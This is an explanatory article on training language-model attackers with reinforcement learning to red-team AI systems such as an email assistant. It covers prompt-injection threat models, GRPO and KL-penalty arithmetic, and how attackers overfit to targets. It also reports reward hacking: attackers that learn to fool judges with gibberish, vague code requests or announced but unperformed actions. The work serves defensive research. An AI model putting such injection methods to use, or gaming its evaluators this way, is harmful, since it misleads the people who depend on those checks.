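# Over-optimisation and drift in reinforcement-learning attacks on language-model systems

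## How an attacker model is trained against a fixed system

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its faults before an adversary does. At first, people did most of the red teaming of language-model systems by typing prompts. Since 2022, researchers have also trained language models to do it through reinforcement learning. The attacking model writes an attack, receives a number (the reward) that reflects whether the attack worked, and becomes more likely to write attacks that earned a high reward. In the simplest setup, the system under attack stays fixed while the attacker improves.

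The success rate at the end of such a training run depends partly on how weak the system is, but also on how the experimenters scored success and on the particular system the attacker practised on.

### The system under attack

An email assistant is an example of a pipeline, a working system built around a language model that includes the model's instructions, retrieved documents, tools and filters. The assistant's developer has written standing instructions for the model (help the owner of the mailbox, ask before sending anything) and connected it to a few tools that search the mailbox, open a message, draft a reply or apply a label. A filter may screen what comes in and what goes out. When the owner asks for a summary of the day's unread mail, the model calls the search tool, opens the messages, receives their text and writes the summary.

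The model receives all of this as one stretch of text, with a stranger's message beside the developer's instructions and the user's request. Nothing in the format guarantees that the model will treat the stranger's message as material to read rather than instructions to follow. This makes prompt injection possible. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the system reads, meant to make the system do something its user did not ask for. It differs from a jailbreak, in which the user's own prompt is the attack.

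In the threat model of *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025), a study of real email agents, an outside attacker knows only the victim's address and controls only the content of the emails sent to it. The attacker has no control over the device, the password, the mail server, the developer's instructions or the owner's request. The assistant's permissions also limit the damage, so a malicious email cannot make an assistant delete anything if it can only search and draft. Other systems can be attacked through more channels. For a browser agent, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) lists email, attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums, social media posts and arbitrary web pages.

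A test of the assistant needs a goal for the attacker. The goal can be harmless, such as getting the assistant to put the label "Test" on an old newsletter when it is supposed to be summarising the mail. Researchers then define the experiment by deciding which text the attacker may write and what counts as success. In OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which describes the company's internal attacker model, every training environment has a threat model made up of these two parts. The attacker may control an email body in one environment, and a banner on a web page or part of a local file in another.

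### The training loop

Training involves three components. The attacker policy is the language model that writes the attacks. "Policy" is a reinforcement-learning term, and here it means a probability distribution over texts. The target is the model or pipeline under attack, and the training target is the one the attacker is trained against. The judge is the classifier, model or program that determines whether an attack succeeded, and so sets the reward.

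Each pass of the loop begins with one task. The attacker policy receives the owner's request, the injected goal and a description of where its text will appear, and it writes several different attacks. The experimenters put each attack into its own copy of the mailbox and let the assistant carry out the owner's request. The judge then scores the outcome of each run, often with just 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training algorithm adjusts the attacker's weights to make the better-scoring attacks more probable, and the next pass starts with the changed policy.

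Training an attacker takes many attempts by the standards of human testing. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) sampled eight attacks for each of 310 training goals in each of 40 epochs, or about 99,000 attacks. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, or 1,536 per pass. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) worked on a smaller scale, training on one pair of user task and injected goal at a time and allowing 260 evaluations per pair.

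"Fixed" means that nobody updates the target during the run. Its answers may still vary, because most models choose their words partly at random, so the same attack can succeed once and fail the next time. But its weaknesses do not change, as they would if the target were also being trained. An attack that works in the tenth pass will therefore work about as often in the hundredth, and training does not push the attacker to look for others.

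Some judges are programs and others are language models, and the choice matters a good deal. In the email example, a short program could check the mailbox afterwards to see whether the newsletter carries the label. AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks that Chen and colleagues used, has checks of this sort. Wen and colleagues parsed the target's output to see whether it had called the right tool with the right parameters. Where no such check is available, a language model may have to read the result. The judge in *PISmith* (2026), a method for training prompt-injection attackers, is GPT-4o-mini. It receives the injected task and the target's response and answers yes or no to whether the response follows the task. A judge that reads only the response has to infer whether the action took place, and a response can announce an action that was never carried out.

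The judge's inputs also matter. *RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for this type of training, describes one pass as sampling a task from a dataset, then an attack from the attacker, a response from the target, and a report from the judge. In its general form, the judge's report depends on the task, the attack and the response. An attacker whose text goes straight to the judge can influence the verdict directly, but with a judge like the one in *PISmith*, it can influence the verdict only through the target's response.

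### What the training maximises

Write x for a task, a for an attack, r(x, a) for the reward, π for the attacker policy and π₀ for the model from which training started. The usual objective is then

J(π) = E[ r(x, a) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the expected reward, which is the average reward over tasks drawn from the training set and the attacks the policy writes for them. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Climbing the Hill* that when the reward is 0 or 1, this average is the share of attacks that succeed at the first attempt. It does not measure how varied the attacks are or how well they work against any target other than the one used in training.

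The second term is the KL penalty, a charge for differing from the starting model. Its measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[ log π(a | x) − log π₀(a | x) ]

where the average runs over attacks from the current policy. The divergence is zero when the two models give every text the same probability, and it grows as the policy comes to favour texts that the starting model would rarely have written. The weight β sets the price. If β is 0.1, an attack that the policy writes ten times as readily as the starting model did costs 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23, out of a possible reward of 1. Practice varies widely. Tava kept the penalty at a weight of 0.005 per token (a token is a word or piece of a word), while Wen and colleagues removed it because it slowed the growth of the reward and limited the success rate.

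Many recent attackers learn through Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Older methods train a second network to predict how much reward to expect, so that the algorithm can tell a good result from an ordinary one. GRPO does without this network and compares each attack with the others written for the same task. For a group of K attacks with rewards r₁ to r_K, the advantage of attack i is

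Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

where m is the mean reward of the group and s its standard deviation. Implementations add a tiny constant to s to avoid dividing by zero.

Suppose the attacker writes eight messages for the newsletter task and two of them get the label applied. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, so their mean m is 0.25. The variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8 = 0.1875, and the standard deviation s is its square root, 0.433. Each successful message gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failed one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. The update raises the probability of the two successful messages and lowers the probability of the other six.

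The same arithmetic for other results shows how strongly the weight of an attack depends on its company:

| Successes among eight attacks | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A lone success counts for more than two and a half times as much as each of four successes. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of the method, because dividing by the standard deviation favours tasks on which the outcomes hardly vary. Dropping the division would remove the bias, but it would also weaken the signal from tasks where almost every attempt fails, and those may be the ones worth learning from. The bias is a problem when training an attacker because, if the judge wrongly marks a single attack as a success,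 that attack also gets the full +2.65.

GRPO also gives every token in an attack the advantage computed for the whole text, so it does not distinguish the words that made the attack succeed from the rest. When an attack succeeds, an incidental phrase becomes more probable along with the phrase that misled the assistant, and only further sampling can separate their effects.

When every attack in a group succeeds or every one fails, the attacker learns nothing from the group, since equal rewards give zero advantages. If a single attack succeeds with probability p, a group of K contains both outcomes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K − p^K. For eight attacks, that is 90% when each has a 25% chance of success, but under 8% when each has a 1% chance. Against well-defended models, the chance of success may be close to zero at the start. When Yin and colleagues trained an attacker directly against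 GPT-5.6-Luna or GPT-5.6-Terra, it ended with a success rate of 0%, and they made progress only after training on less robust models first. Chen and colleagues addressed the same problem by adding a second language model's judgement to the reward. This model compares each new attack with the best one so far and estimates which is more likely to work, so even a group of failures yields a ranking. The reward then depends on these estimates as well as on actual results, and the estimates can introduce errors of their own.

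The algorithm also limits the size of each update by clipping. The objective uses the ratio between a token's probability under the policy being updated and its probability at the start of that update, and it clips this ratio, in Tava's runs to between 0.8 and 1.2. Once a token in a successful attack has become 1.2 times as probable, the reward term no longer favours raising its probability further in that update, although the probability can still rise past that point. Clipping does not limit the total change over many updates, because each update measures the ratio from its own starting point, and only the KL penalty compares the policy with the starting model. Twenty-four updates that each stopped exactly at 1.2 could make an improbable token about 80 times as probable.

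### Why developers train attackers

The method goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), in which one model wrote questions for a 280-billion-parameter chatbot and was rewarded according to a classifier for offensive text. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to prompt injection, with a separate yes-or-no criterion for each of the attacker's goals. By July 2026 OpenAI had trained an attacker model, GPT-Red, with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs, and had used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6.

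One practical reason to train an attacker model is that human red-teaming takes time to design and run and, as OpenAI notes, cannot supply attacks in the volume and variety needed to train a more robust model. Human testers may also find fewer working attacks. In a replica of an earlier public challenge, which targeted GPT-5.1 and used scenarios GPT-Red had not trained on, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%.

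Fixed lists of known attacks are easy to run, but they now rarely work on modern models. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 injection test cases, Yin and colleagues measured a 0% success rate against GPT-6-Luna for both a standard template and their attacker model before training. After training on other models, the same attacker succeeded in 21.4% of single attempts, revealing a weakness that testing with the template alone would have missed.

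Reinforcement learning also suits the problem because it can learn from late, sparse feedback without access to the target's weights. An attack on an agent may take many steps before anyone can tell whether it worked, and the result is then only a yes or no. OpenAI gives this as one reason for using the method against the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, and adds that a determined human attacker also tries, observes and tries again. In December 2025 the company shipped a security update to Atlas after its automated attacker found a new class of prompt injections. Because that attacker could test drafts in a simulator and read the target's reasoning, which OpenAI does not disclose to outside users, its results are better evidence of which vulnerabilities exist than of how soon an outsider would find them.

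### From the training score to the deployed system

The usual measure of an attacker is the attack success rate, or ASR, the share of attacks that succeed. ASR@k is the share of test cases where at least one of k attempts succeeds. The attacker that Yin and colleagues trained up to GPT-5.6-Terra reached 18.3% at one attempt and 45.0% at ten. If every attempt on every case had an independent 18.3% chance of success, ten attempts would break about 87% of the cases. The actual figure is much lower because the attacker breaks some cases repeatedly and others hardly ever.

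Both measures depend on the judge's verdicts, and repeated attempts make it more likely that the judge will record at least one failed attack as a success. If a judge wrongly accepts 2% of failed attacks, independently each time, then ten failed attempts on the same case have an 18% chance of producing at least one recorded success.

True success means that the target did in fact what the injected goal required, whatever the judge recorded. A developer who reads a training score usually wants to know the true success rate on some deployed system, and the distance between the two figures splits into two parts:

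judged success on the training target − true success on the deployed target = judge error + target gap

Judge error is judged success minus true success, both measured on the training target. The target gap is true success on the training target minus true success on the deployed target. Their sum is judged success on the training target minus true success on the deployed target, because true success on the training target cancels out.

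Suppose the judge marks 90% of the attacks on the email assistant as successful in training. A careful check of the mailboxes finds the label in 80% of the runs. The same attacks succeed 50% of the time against the assistant that customers use. The training score overstates the deployed figure by 40 points, of which 10 are judge error and 30 are target gap. With only the 90% and 50% figures, someone could not tell whether to repair the judge or train against a wider range of targets. The 80% figure takes extra work, since a person or a stricter program has to recheck the verdicts. Perez and colleagues recommended something similar in 2022. They wrote that a classifier that produces many false alarms should only propose candidates for other classifiers or people to confirm.

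The sum is meaningful only if all three figures refer to the same tasks and the same number of attempts. Comparing an ASR@10 from training with an ASR@1 from deployment would attribute the effect of having nine fewer attempts to the judge or the target. Judge error is also a net figure, so mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. A judge that accepts 12 failures and misses 2 successes in every 100 runs has an error of 10 points, while one that makes 15 mistakes in each direction has an error of zero, even though it gives the attacker the wrong result in 30 of every 100 runs.

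The target gap also needs careful interpretation, because it depends on the strength of the two targets as well as the attacker's habits. Wen and colleagues trained an attacker against Gemini-2.5-Flash and an easier model. It succeeded in 92% of tests on Gemini-2.5-Flash and 10% on Claude-4-Sonnet. A program checked the tool calls, so judge error was probably small and nearly all of the 82-point difference is target gap. We can't tell from this figure how much of the gap comes from attacks that work only on Gemini and how much from Claude being harder to attack by any method. The gap can also be negative. The attacker that succeeded in 18.3% of tests on GPT-5.6-Terra, its last training target, reached 71.4% on DeepSeek-v4-flash, which was not used in its training.

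Judge error is a defect for almost any purpose, because the developer learns nothing about the assistant from an attack that did not work. A target gap may be harmless. A company that wants to find the vulnerabilities in one release before shipping it has good reason to prefer an attacker that specialises in that release, and loses nothing if the attacks fail elsewhere. Overfitting to a target is a fault only when the attacker is also meant for other targets, such as the next version of the assistant or the same model with different instructions and filters.

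## When the attacker learns to fool the judge

In the email example, the judge overstated the attacker's success by 10 points at the end of training. Some of that error may have been there from the start, but training can add to it, because an attack that the judge wrongly marks as a success earns the same reward as one that worked.

### What counts as over-optimisation

A proxy stands in for a quantity that is harder to measure. In attacker training, judged success is the proxy for true success, which is what the developer cares about. Over-optimisation begins when further training still raises the proxy but no longer raises true success. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the true reward must fall as the proxy rises, so a plateau would not count.

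Suppose someone had checked the mailboxes at three points in the run:

| Check | Judged success | True success | Judge error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60% | 58% | 2 points |
| Middle | 88% | 82% | 6 points |
| End | 90% | 80% | 10 points |

Between the early and middle checks, the judge's error triples, but the attacker also becomes much better at getting the label applied. Over-optimisation starts only after the middle check. A developer who checked only at the end would find the same 10-point error whether true success had peaked or was still rising. Small declines are also hard to detect. The developer would have to recheck about 3,000 runs at each of the two points for a fall from 82% to 80% to exceed twice its standard error.

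### The rise and fall of true reward

The standard measurement of this effect comes from chatbot training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot then trains on the reward model's scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested how far those scores could be trusted. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans and treated its scores as the truth, or "gold". They trained smaller proxy reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then trained a chatbot against each proxy, without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score.

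The gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed the curve

R(d) = d (α − β log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π₀)

R is the gold score relative to the starting model, and d measures how far the policy has moved from that model. The constants α and β come from fitting the curve to the data, and this β has nothing to do with the weight of a KL penalty. At d = 1 the logarithm is zero, so α is the gold score at that distance. β determines how quickly the benefit of moving further shrinks. The slope of the curve is α − β − β log d, which reaches zero at

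d* = exp(α/β − 1)

At this peak the gold score is βd*. Beyond it the score declines, and at e (about 2.7) times the peak distance the policy is no better than the starting model. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, the score peaks at d = 4.5 (a KL divergence of 20), and the whole gain is gone at d = 12.2 (a divergence of 148). The formula fails very close to the start, where it gives an infinite slope.

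Larger proxy models had a smaller β and almost the same α, so their peak came later and was higher. The size of the policy had little effect on when the peak came. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

Gao and colleagues explain the two constants differently. If a proxy score is the true score plus independent random noise, then selecting for high proxy scores partly selects for high noise. When both are normally distributed, the real share of any gain is Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)), where X is the true score and Z the noise. With equal variances, half of the apparent improvement is real. Such noise makes the proxy overstate progress, but it can't make the true score fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the policy writing texts unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always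 better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length after it stops helping.

Training the judge on more labels delays the problem, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad and colleagues repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best attainable true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed to the policy. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%. The law also implies that the allowed divergence should grow with log M, because allowing more would let the policy exploit errors that the labels cannot correct. They tested the law by picking the best of up to 8,192 sampled answers and by reweighting such samples, so it remains untested for policies trained with reinforcement learning.

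Another remedy is to retrain the reward model as the policy changes. The 2022 curve gives a prediction for this. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same in every round, the total is

k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d (α − β log d) + β d log k

so the gain from retraining is βd log k. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested retraining over four rounds without relying on those assumptions. In each round they collected preferences on the latest policy's answers, trained a new reward model and optimised a policy against it. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the divergence passed about 200, and in the fourth it stayed positive. The improvements faded after three rounds, however, and some over-optimisation persisted under every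 design they tried.

Keeping the labels from all earlier rounds and restarting each round from the original policy worked best. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, a policy that had over-optimised could not recover, even with a better reward model. For attacker training, this suggests having people label the newest attacks, adding those labels to the old ones, and restarting the attacker from its original policy against the improved judge. However, the experiments used small chatbots and a simulated human, and an attacker has a different task.

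### Why a judge invites exploitation

An attacker can exploit a judge's errors when they depend on the text, so that some kinds of failed attack pass much more often than others. Errors that are equally likely whatever the attack looks like slow learning down but do not misdirect it. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 10% of all kinds of failed attack and wrongly rejects 10% of all kinds of successful ones. The judged success rate is then 10% plus 0.8 times the true success rate, so the attacker can raise the judged rate only by raising the true rate.

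In a toy model of this problem, 89% of the starting attacker's attempts are weak injections that work 10% of the time, and 10% are stronger ones that work 40% of the time. The last 1% never work, but they lead the assistant to write a reply that the judge mistakes for success 60% of the time. The judge makes no other mistakes. Training that maximises expected reward minus a KL penalty would ideally multiply each attack's starting probability by exp(reward / penalty weight), then rescale the results to add up to 1. A lower penalty weight means stronger optimisation.

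| Penalty weight | Share of attacks that only fool the judge | Judged success | True success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 13.5% | 12.9% |
| 0.2 | 8% | 23.4% | 18.4% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 40.7% | 20.4% |
| 0.05 | 84% | 56.7% | 6.2% |

At first, the strong injections displace the weak ones and true success rises. As optimisation gets stronger, the attacks that fool the judge displace both, because they score 60% against the strong injections' 40%. A test on the starting attacker's output would have correctly measured the judge's accuracy as 99.4%, but that figure stopped being relevant once the attacker changed the mix of texts the judge had to assess. A judge therefore needs rechecking on attacks from late in the run. The same pressure acts on anything else in the reward, including a score for variety.

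### Gibberish that outscores good answers

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) examine how large such errors can be in a respected reward model. Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of how well reward models tell good answers from bad. They trained an 8-billion-parameter attacker with GRPO, using 10,000 prompts from real conversations and eight responses per prompt. Before the reward model scored each response, a fixed random substitution replaced its tokens with others, turning ordinary sentences into nonsense. The attacker received only the resulting score, and training used no KL penalty.

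The scrambled responses had a mean score of −18.15 before training and +43.78 after it. GPT-5's answers to the same prompts averaged +17.48. In the final test, which used 100 new prompts with eight responses each, all 800 responses scored above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt, compared with only nine at the start. The winning responses are fragments of code and of several languages, repeated over and over.

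The reward model gave high scores to particular patterns that reinforcement learning found, not to strange text in general. Sequences of randomly chosen tokens averaged −3.42, and none of them beat GPT-5. In a variant with a different substitution, scores also depended on length. Responses cut off at 1,792 tokens scored about +7, while those with the full 2,048 tokens scored above +30. A second reward model, built on Qwen3-8B, was somewhat more resistant, but it still scored 743 of 800 scrambled responses above GPT-5's answers.

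The experiment shows that a reward model can do well on a benchmark and still have enormous errors that an attacker can find from scores alone. It is weaker evidence about how often attackers find such errors in ordinary red teaming. Zhang and colleagues designed the substitution to push the search out of natural language, and their target was a general model of human preferences, not a judge of attacks. Their attacker's text also went straight to the reward model, and this setup is easier to exploit than one in which the judge reads only the target's response.

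### One detector or many judges

Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) describe an example from red teaming itself in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*. In early experiments, they trained a separate attacker for each of three goals, one of which was to make the target write malware. The reward came from a detector in garak, an open-source tool that scans language models for weaknesses. Whether code is malicious often depends on who runs it and why, so the malware detector checked only whether the response contained any code. The attacker learned to ask vaguely for a security-related script. The target usually wrote some code, and the detector counted that as a success.

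Some attackers whose instructions contained a sample attack learned a different shortcut, which was to repeat the sample. A copied attack may work, so the judge is not necessarily wrong to count it as a success, but the developer learns nothing from it that was not already in the instructions.

Padmakumar and colleagues then trained a general attacker on 15 goals with about 36,000 different instructions. For each goal, a large language model wrote five yes-or-no questions about the target's response, and a judge model used them to decide whether the attack had succeeded. The researchers found no significant examples of reward hacking, and the attacks they inspected were more specific. They credit the detailed instructions and the variety of judging criteria. This is plausible because a trick that satisfies one set of questions will often fail another. However, they changed the goals, the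 instructions and the judge at once, so the comparison cannot show which change helped. They also relied on reading samples and did not measure the rate of false successes.

The best attacker reached 85% on the training goals, against 34% for the same model before training. A language model judged these attacks, and the questions were of the same kind as in training. On six new goals, scored by garak's detectors, the attacker reached 29%, against 21% before training. This much smaller gain could be due to the different judge, the different goals or both, so the final scores don't show whether the attacker had learned to fool the judge.

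### Scoring the same attacks with other judges

A cleaner test keeps the attacker and its goals and changes only the judge. In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) did this for TRACE, their method for training an attacker that jailbreaks a model over several turns of conversation. The HarmBench classifier, a language model that labels responses as harmful or not, supplied both the training reward and the main results. To find out whether TRACE had only learned to fool this classifier, they rescored TRACE and nine other methods with two judges not used in TRACE's training, Llama Guard 4 and GPT-4o. They trained one TRACE attacker against two targets together and others against one target each. TROJail and Siren are earlier trained attackers. The figures are success rates at one attempt, averaged over three targets and three sets of harmful requests.

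| Method | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE, two targets | 87.1% | 86.0% | 77.7% |
| TRACE, one target | 85.0% | 81.5% | 80.7% |
| TROJail | 70.0% | 71.4% | 62.4% |
| Siren | 64.8% | 67.7% | 67.4% |

Both versions of TRACE stay at least 10 points ahead of every other method under the new judges, which suggests that most of their advantage did not come from errors peculiar to the HarmBench classifier. However, the two versions swap places in the ranking under GPT-4o, as do TROJail and Siren. He and colleagues write that all scores fall under GPT-4o, but by their own averages five of the eleven entries rise.

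The 9-point drop for the two-target attacker does not measure judge error, because GPT-4o applied a stricter rule, counting a response as harmful only if it received the highest score and directly answered the original request. Much of the drop comes from a single target, Llama-3.1-8B, on which the attacker's average fell from 87% to 69%. The score for AutoDAN-Turbo, which searches for attack strategies without training its attacker model, also fell on that target, from 47% to 32%. A stricter standard would lower both scores even if neither method had exploited judge errors. Agreement between the judges does not prove that the attacks worked either, because all three are language models and may make the same mistakes. Replacing the judge exposes errors specific to one judge, but people have to read a sample of the responses to find the errors the judges share.

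### When a program checks the result

When success means that a tool call was executed, a program can check for it, which removes some judge error, though not necessarily all of it. Persuasive text can't change what the program finds in a mailbox, for example, so the attacker gains nothing by making the assistant announce an action it never took.

However, a program can still misjudge an attack if it checks the wrong thing. The malware detector that the attacker exploited was also a program, but it looked for code, which was a poor stand-in for malware. A check on tool calls can go wrong in the same way. If it looks only for a call to the labelling tool, it will accept a call that labels the wrong message. If it demands one exact set of parameters, it may reject a call that reaches the same result by another route. Training steers the attacker towards calls that are wrongly accepted, because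 they are rewarded, and away from those that are wrongly rejected, which leaves real weaknesses hidden.

The attacker can also exploit some checks that search the assistant's output for text in the format of a tool call. Such text could appear even when the attack fails, because the assistant might quote the malicious instruction while refusing it, or make a call that a permission rule then blocks or the owner declines to confirm. The attacker would receive a reward in each case, and with enough attempts it could learn to produce these outcomes. Reading the tool's own log or the mailbox closes this gap. Even then, the assistant might have applied the label for an innocent reason, such as to carry out the owner's request. Running the same task without the attack would reveal that.

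Padmakumar and colleagues inspected the verdicts of garak's detectors, which read text and do not observe actions, and found errors in both directions. Some responses marked as failures contained code in a form the detector did not recognise, such as PowerShell. In other cases, the target refused the exact request but supplied something related, and it took a security expert to judge how dangerous the result was. For another goal, the attacker's instructions did not say that the target had to produce an image link, which the detector looked for, so the attacks produced related output but scored zero.

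Even a check without bugs measures only the event its author chose. One of garak's detectors looks for image links that would send personal data to an outside address. In the experiments, the links often contained a placeholder because the target had no personal data to leak, so the event occurred without harming anyone. Conversely, in the email example, a check for the label would miss an attack that failed to apply it but made the assistant forward a private message. Gao and colleagues noted the same limit in their 2022 experiment, which could not capture a mismatch between the gold labels and what people actually want. The email label is a proxy for the assistant's willingness to obey a stranger. An attacker could become excellent at getting harmless labels applied, with every success genuine, and the developer would still not know whether the assistant would delete or send a message on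 a stranger's instructions.

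## When the attacker learns one target's quirks

A perfect judge would remove judge error but would not reduce the target gap. Every attack on the email assistant could succeed in getting the label applied and still fail on another assistant, because the attacks depend on a quirk of the first, such as susceptibility to a particular phrase.

### Overfitting to a target and overfitting to tasks

An attacker overfits to its training target when the target gap, the difference between its success rates on that target and on another, widens during training. A single measurement of the gap can't establish overfitting, because the other target may be harder to attack. A widening gap can be harmless. If training raises an attacker's success rate from 10% to 80% on its training target and from 5% to 40% on another, the gap grows from 5 to 40 percentage points, but the attacker also succeeds eight times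 as often on the other target. Overfitting becomes harmful when success on the other target stalls or falls while success on the training target keeps rising.

An attacker can also overfit to its training tasks. It might learn to make an assistant apply labels but fail to make the same assistant draft a reply. Training on more varied tasks would help, but the attacker could still rely on the assistant's quirks. To measure the two kinds of overfitting separately, researchers have to test the attacker on new tasks with the same assistant and on the original tasks with a new one.

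Chen and colleagues found a case of overfitting to tasks. They used RL-Hammer, Wen and colleagues' training method, to train an attacker against GPT-5-nano on 114 banking tasks. They then tested it on eight pairs of user task and injected goal from four areas. Against GPT-5-nano, the model it was trained against, the attacker succeeded on the two banking pairs and failed on the other six, so a change of target cannot explain the failures. The unfamiliar pairs may also have been harder, since Chen and colleagues' own method succeeded in only 10% of its attempts on the same eight pairs.

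In a milder example, Yin and colleagues trained their attacker only on the GitHub tasks in AgentDyn. Against GPT-5.6-Terra, it succeeded in 29.2% of single attempts on GitHub tasks, 17.9% on daily-life tasks and 7.9% on shopping tasks. An overall success rate therefore depends on the mix of tasks as well as the target.

### A model with three strategies

Training can damage transfer to other targets even when every reward is correct. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the attacker has three strategies. A useless one never works. A general one works 60% of the time on the training target and 50% of the time on other targets. A specific one works 90% of the time on the training target but only 10% of the time on other targets. At the start, the attacker uses the useless strategy 90% of the time, the general one 9% and the specific one 1%.

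As in the toy model of the judge, ideal training multiplies each starting share by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results, where β is the weight of the KL penalty.

| Penalty weight β | General share | Specific share | Success on training target | Success elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9% | 1% | 6% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 38% | 11% | 33% | 20% |
| 0.15 | 50% | 41% | 67% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 69% | 80% | 22% |
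| 0.05 | 2% | 98% | 89% | 11% |

At first, both working strategies displace the useless one, and success rises everywhere. Then the specific strategy displaces the general one. The ratio between their shares is

specific / general = (0.01 / 0.09) × exp(0.3 / β)

where 0.3 is the difference between their success rates on the training target. The shares are equal when β = 0.3 / ln 9, or about 0.14. Success elsewhere does not appear in the formula, so nothing in training protects the strategy that transfers. Transfer peaks at about 29% when β is close to 0.16 and training success is about 64%. Stronger optimisation then adds 25 points on the training target and takes away 18 elsewhere.

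The same numbers show why a successful attack is weaker evidence about other systems after training. If success on the training target and success elsewhere are independent given the strategy, an attack that has worked on the training target has a 44% chance of working elsewhere before training and an 11% chance after training at β = 0.05. Success on the training target is a proxy for success elsewhere, and optimising the proxy weakens the connection between them, much as it does when the proxy is a judge's score.

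An attacker trained without a KL penalty can follow the same path during training. In an idealised version of training, each update multiplies a strategy's weight by exp(step size × reward), so the sum of the step sizes takes the place of 1/β. Stopping early therefore acts like a KL penalty. This matters because neither Wen and colleagues nor He and colleagues used one.

The decline is not inevitable. If the specific strategy worked only 60% of the time on the training target, it would have no advantage over the general strategy, which would keep its nine-to-one lead however long training lasted. The success rate on other systems would then level off at 46%. The result depends on whether attacks on the training target's quirks succeed more often than attacks on the weaknesses it shares with other systems, and on how easily the attacker can find those quirks.

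### Transfer midway through training

Wen and colleagues observed something like the model's peak. They trained an attacker against Llama-3.1-8B, an easy target, and tested it during training on Meta-SecAlign-8B, a same-sized model fine-tuned to ignore injected instructions. Midway through, the attacker occasionally found strategies that also worked on the more robust model. But when they trained the attacker on the easy model first and then moved it to a robust one, it had overfitted and transferred poorly. Its rewards against GPT-4o stayed near zero even when training continued on GPT-4o.

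This observation supports the idea that the last attacker from a run may not be the best one to use elsewhere. It is weak evidence for the model's exact curve, because it covers only one pair of targets and the successes were occasional. A policy may also lose a transferable strategy by chance as it settles on a few attacks, even if it hasn't found a quirk that earns more reward.

Their final results cover more targets. Each row below is an attacker, and each column is a model they tested it on, using 100 injection goals held out from training. All the attackers also trained against Llama-3.1-8B.

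| Trained against | Llama-3.1-8B | SecAlign-8B | SecAlign-70B | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Claude-4-Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B only | 100% | 43% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| SecAlign-8B | 98% | 98% | 99% | 11% | 1% | 0% | 4% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 14% | 70% | 98% | 7% | 1% | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 26% | 30% | 5% | 92% | 0% | 4% | 2% |
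| GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 | 100% | 40% | 63% | 63% | 29% | 72% | 18% | 17% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 93% | 18% | 17% | 63% | 5% | 0% | 92% | 10% |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 91% | 27% | 45% | 26% | 2% | 0% | 24% | 77% |

The attacker trained only on Llama went from 25% to 100% on that model and stayed at 0% on GPT-4o. Both tests used goals that were not in its training, so overfitting to the training goals cannot explain the difference.

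The target is the same throughout a column, so differences within the column come from the attackers. No attacker trained only on other models succeeded against GPT-5 more than 1% of the time. Those low rates alone would be weak evidence of overfitting, because GPT-5 might have resisted every learned attack. But an attacker trained partly on GPT-5 succeeded 72% of the time, so GPT-5 had weaknesses that the other attackers had not learned to exploit. Similarly, the attacker that specialised in GPT-5-mini succeeded against it 92% of the time, while those that had never trained on it succeeded 0% to 7% of the time.

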